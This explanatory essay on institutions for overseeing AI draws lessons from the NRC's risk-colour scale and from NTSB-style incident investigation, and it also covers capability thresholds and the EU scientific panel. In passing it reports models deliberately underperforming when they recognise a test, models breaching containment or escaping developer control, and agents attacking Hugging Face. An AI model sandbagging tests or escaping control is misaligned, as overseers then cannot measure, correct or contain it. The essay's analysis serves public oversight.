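Public attention had also faded by 2026. Some members of Congress seemed unfamiliar with the merger plan when reporters asked about it, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026). A legislature can also weaken a safety mandate without merging agencies. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology.

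Several AI oversight bodies, or the ministries they belong to, also promote the industry. The American testing centre defends American companies against foreign regulation, and UK AISI belongs to a ministry that seeks investment from developers. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, but it also invites European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation hubs, according to the European Commission. Moving promotion elsewhere would remove one reason to go easy on developers, but people would still disagree about which harms count as safety risks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people would distrust a body that tested only for the dangers that worry developers and security officials, and not for their own concerns, such as jobs, privacy and inequality. A statute could reduce that distrust by listing the harms the body covers and naming the agencies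 responsible for the others.

### The nuclear colour scale

Since 2000 the NRC has ranked its inspectors' findings by estimated risk. For most problems at a running reactor, analysts estimate how much the problem increased the yearly chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to start breaking down. The NRC assigns the finding a colour based on the size of that increase and responds according to the colour.

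| Colour | Added chance of core damage per reactor-year | Response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes the problem, and routine inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection that looks for related problems |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | An extensive inspection of the whole plant and its management |

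Suppose a faulty pump would add 24 chances in a million if it stayed broken all year. If the company repairs it after three months, the pump has added only 6 in a million, and the finding is white. If nobody notices for a year, the finding is yellow.

Inspectors do not calculate this for every finding. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), a first screening rates low-risk findings green, which leaves specialists more time for the rest. Every quarter the NRC combines the findings with performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and places each reactor in one of five columns. Several poor ratings move a reactor closer to the last column, where the NRC does not let it operate.

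The previous system graded plants in four to seven broad categories. It lost credibility after Time magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant on its cover in 1996. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, considers the colour scale an improvement. Its *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* explains that the NRC now examines 24 areas, and examines them more often, which should reveal a decline earlier.

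The scale cannot rank a problem nobody has found. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. The NRC had been rating the plant green and rated the corrosion red only after the discovery. Companies can also contest a risk estimate before the NRC makes the colour final. Halving an estimate can turn a yellow finding into a white one, so a company has good reason to pay its own analysts to dispute the details.

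### Capability thresholds

The NRC's analysts can estimate small probabilities because they know how a reactor's parts fit together and how often those parts fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 20. If these failures are independent, engineers can estimate that the plant will lose all power about once in 20,000 years, even if no plant has ever had that accident.

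Nobody can do the same for an AI model. It has no components with known failure rates and no agreed equivalent of core damage, and the chance of an attack depends on people who change their methods when defences improve. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that tests become too easy for new models, that testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate means little once a developer has changed the model. According to research that Mehta cites, some models also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately do badly.

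Capability thresholds are based on whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, rather than on how likely a disaster is. A developer or regulator decides in advance which test result would be worrying and which safeguards must follow. Deciding in advance matters because a developer with a finished product has a strong incentive to judge a bad result tolerable.

Random variation makes a single threshold unreliable. Suppose a regulator demands extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 of 50 hacking tasks. A model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time will average 20, but it will complete fewer than 20 in about 45 per cent of tests. If the regulator instead orders a closer look at any model that completes at least 14, it will miss that model only about 3 per cent of the time. The lower threshold also produces more false alarms, because a weaker model that succeeds 25 per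 cent of the time will reach 14 in about 36 per cent of tests. That is probably a good trade for a first screening, since missing a danger could be much worse than spending some staff time on a false alarm.

The EU's AI Act uses a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has to assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is hard to dispute and applies before anyone has tested the model, but it doesn't account for what the model can access once it is running.

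Mehta proposes a score that multiplies three numbers: the computing power used for training, the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems. He measures the last two from 0 to 1 against the most autonomous and most widely used models. A model with 10 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.3 and a reach of 0.1 scores 0.3. A smaller model with 4 units, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.5 scores 1.8, so it would get attention first. Mehta sets a minimum for reach because a powerful model cut off from every network would otherwise score almost zero, even though its developer could connect it at any time.

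His score estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do, but not how likely it is to misbehave. It also doesn't suit every danger, since a model with little autonomy could still explain how to make a pathogen. Mehta would use the score to set the routine level of safeguards, and would tighten them at once if a model failed a test for a dangerous capability. He also wants government to assign each type of danger to a group of specialists with an agreed plan before anything goes wrong, much as each of the NRC's colours has a fixed response.

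### Dividing 1,000 staff hours

Thresholds help an oversight body sort models, but it also has to choose which questions to study. Suppose it has 1,000 staff hours and four candidate questions that would each take 450 hours. It can study two and keep 100 hours for checking its estimates. For each question, the staff estimate the harm, the chance of that harm within a year, and the share of the harm that their work would prevent. They multiply the three to get the expected benefit.

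| Question | Harm if it happens | Chance in a year | Share prevented | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does hiring software unfairly reject disabled applicants? | $300 million | 1 in 2 | 20% | $30 million |
| Does a model help people make a pathogen? | $1 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | 10% | $20 million |
| Does it help criminals shut down hospitals? | $2 billion | 1 in 10 | 6% | $12 million |
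| Does it help fraudsters write better messages? | $5 billion | Certain | 0.1% | $5 million |

Fraud has by far the highest expected harm, but it ranks last because the body can do so little about it. The best choice is to study hiring and pathogens, for a total benefit of $50 million.

Now suppose the chance of a pathogen attack is really 1 in 50,000. The benefit of studying it falls to $2 million, the question drops from second place to last, and the body should study hospitals instead. If the chance is really 1 in 500, the benefit rises to $200 million and the question moves to first place, but the body would still study pathogens and hiring.

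Underestimating the probability would cost far more than overestimating it. If the staff assume 1 in 50,000 and the truth is 1 in 500, they get a benefit of $42 million when they could have had $230 million. If they assume 1 in 500 and the truth is 1 in 50,000, they get $32 million when they could have had $42 million. Staff who consider all three estimates equally likely should use the average benefit, $74 million, which puts pathogens first.

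The same arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone can move a favourite question to the top by imagining a larger disaster, or by claiming that the work would prevent 10 per cent of the harm when 1 per cent is more realistic. The body could ask for a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, then spend some of its spare 100 hours testing the weakest step. If the model cannot help with a step that every attacker must complete, the body should lower the estimate.

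Staff can also use spare hours to test estimates that are easy to check. A small trial might show that new advice to banks would prevent 1 per cent of the fraud, not the estimated 0.1 per cent. The estimated benefit would then rise to $50 million, and fraud would move from last to first in the ranking. But no trial could distinguish a 1 in 5,000 chance of a pathogen attack from a 1 in 50,000 chance.

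Weighing an unfair rejection against a death is a value judgement, so the people who set those weights should answer to the public. Publishing the table would help, because a developer that wanted the body to stop studying hospitals would have to argue publicly for a different number, and a safety or civil rights group that felt neglected could see which estimate to challenge.

### Outside experts who can raise an alarm

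Staff may rank the questions badly or leave one out. The EU's AI Act therefore gives a panel of outside scientists a formal way to warn the EU AI Office. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms.

The membership rules try to keep out both industry and national governments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members must have no conflict of interest with a developer, must publicly declare their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. No country may have more than three members, and at least 80 per cent must come from the EU and closely associated countries. Most members work at universities.

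The field is so small that even strict rules cannot prevent close ties within it. Miles Brundage, one of the American members, used to work at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk, a Swedish member, works for METR and was one of three outsiders who examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face break-in. His experience should help the panel ask better questions, though METR depends on OpenAI for access to models.

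The panel's main power is to issue a qualified alert under Article 90 of the Act. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. It must identify the developer's contact point and give the facts and reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office can then demand documents, test the model itself or request safeguards.

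The Commission does not have to act when the scientific panel alerts it to a systemic risk. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, it "may" use its powers after an alert, and the article sets no deadline for a decision. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. The panel can therefore make a question awkward for officials to ignore, but it cannot force them to take it up.

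Under American law, the transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to any recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and must explain any refusal. A similar duty would add little to the AI Office's work and would give the European Parliament a record to examine.

The voting rule can also slow specialists down. If only eight members know enough about hacking to recognise a new danger, they have to persuade 23 others who must largely take their word for it. Requiring fewer votes would let specialists act faster but would also produce more weak alerts, each taking up the AI Office's time. One compromise would be to let a group of specialists publish a short warning on their own and keep the majority vote for formal alerts.

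There is no public record of a qualified alert so far. The Commission had planned to rely on alerts between August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and August 2026, when it gained its full enforcement powers (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel until ten months into that period.

The panel has had some influence without issuing a formal alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)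 questions whether the AI Act covers such models. Uncertainty about this could also hamper a formal alert.

At their November meeting, members could also suggest subjects for future work to discuss with the AI Office. They began planning work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Working on all four offers some protection against an agenda built around the latest incident.

### Investigating incidents independently

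Investigating a serious incident reveals a danger that nobody had ranked highly enough. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the best-known procedure for learning from such incidents. It began inside the Transportation Department, but Congress made it independent in 1974 so that it could freely criticise the department and the Federal Aviation Administration.

The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses but cannot regulate or fine anyone. It lets the manufacturer and the airline help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, while its own staff write the analysis. The staff then present their report to the board's members at a public meeting (NTSB, 2026). The members decide on the probable cause and recommend changes. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which keeps the investigation separate from the dispute over who pays.

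The people who receive recommendations can still ignore them. The US National Transportation Safety Board had asked for decades for equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. Congress agreed to require it in civilian aircraft only in November 2026, nearly two years after a collision near Washington killed 67 people, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. Lawmakers were still negotiating over military aircraft.

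The AI incidents of 2026 received nothing equivalent in the United States. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in itself, with help from advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also allowed two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

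| | NTSB crash investigation | Review by Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Subpoena | OpenAI's consent |
| Typical or actual length | One to two years | Six days at OpenAI |
| Subject | Every likely cause, including management and regulators | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Publication | Public meeting and report | Public report with redactions by OpenAI |

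The reviewers state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That makes the report more credible, but it covers only what they saw in six days. On the day the report was published, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. A study of the agents' reasoning also cannot explain why managers let training continue after staff noticed unusual messages, which an accident investigator would want to know.

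Several groups have asked for more independent investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including how training produced the behaviour. A coalition asked the Trump administration to open an independent inquiry, MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. In a piece quoted by Common Dreams, two advocates of a federal investigator objected that everyone who had examined the break-in did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent".

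The EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to a compulsory inquiry, because the companies can be fined for misleading answers. But the office is also their regulator, which gives a company that expects a penalty a reason to let its lawyers write the answers. It also gives the office a reason to avoid asking whether its own supervision was too weak.

Two bills in Congress would each create a US board to investigate cyber incidents. Senator Edward Markey's bill, introduced in September, would set up an independent five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would put a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).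 Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board could not regulate or assign liability, and that a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation.

Recent experience supports creating an independent board by statute. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board by executive action. The board had no subpoena power, but it still found that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had led to a breach of the company's email service. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A board inside CISA, which is part of the department, would also have to judge CISA's own part in an incident.

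Both bills focus on cyber incidents, so neither board would have an obvious reason to investigate a model that helped someone with a pathogen or encouraged a user's suicide, unless someone also broke into a computer system. A broader law could let the board investigate any AI incident above a stated level of harm, and less harmful ones that could easily have been worse.

An investigator also has to hear about incidents. Mehta points out that the American testing centre has no authority to make companies report them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill still in committee in September, would require developers of the most capable models to report them, according to Saxena. Markey's bill would add a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse was a near miss, and a clear account of it would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.
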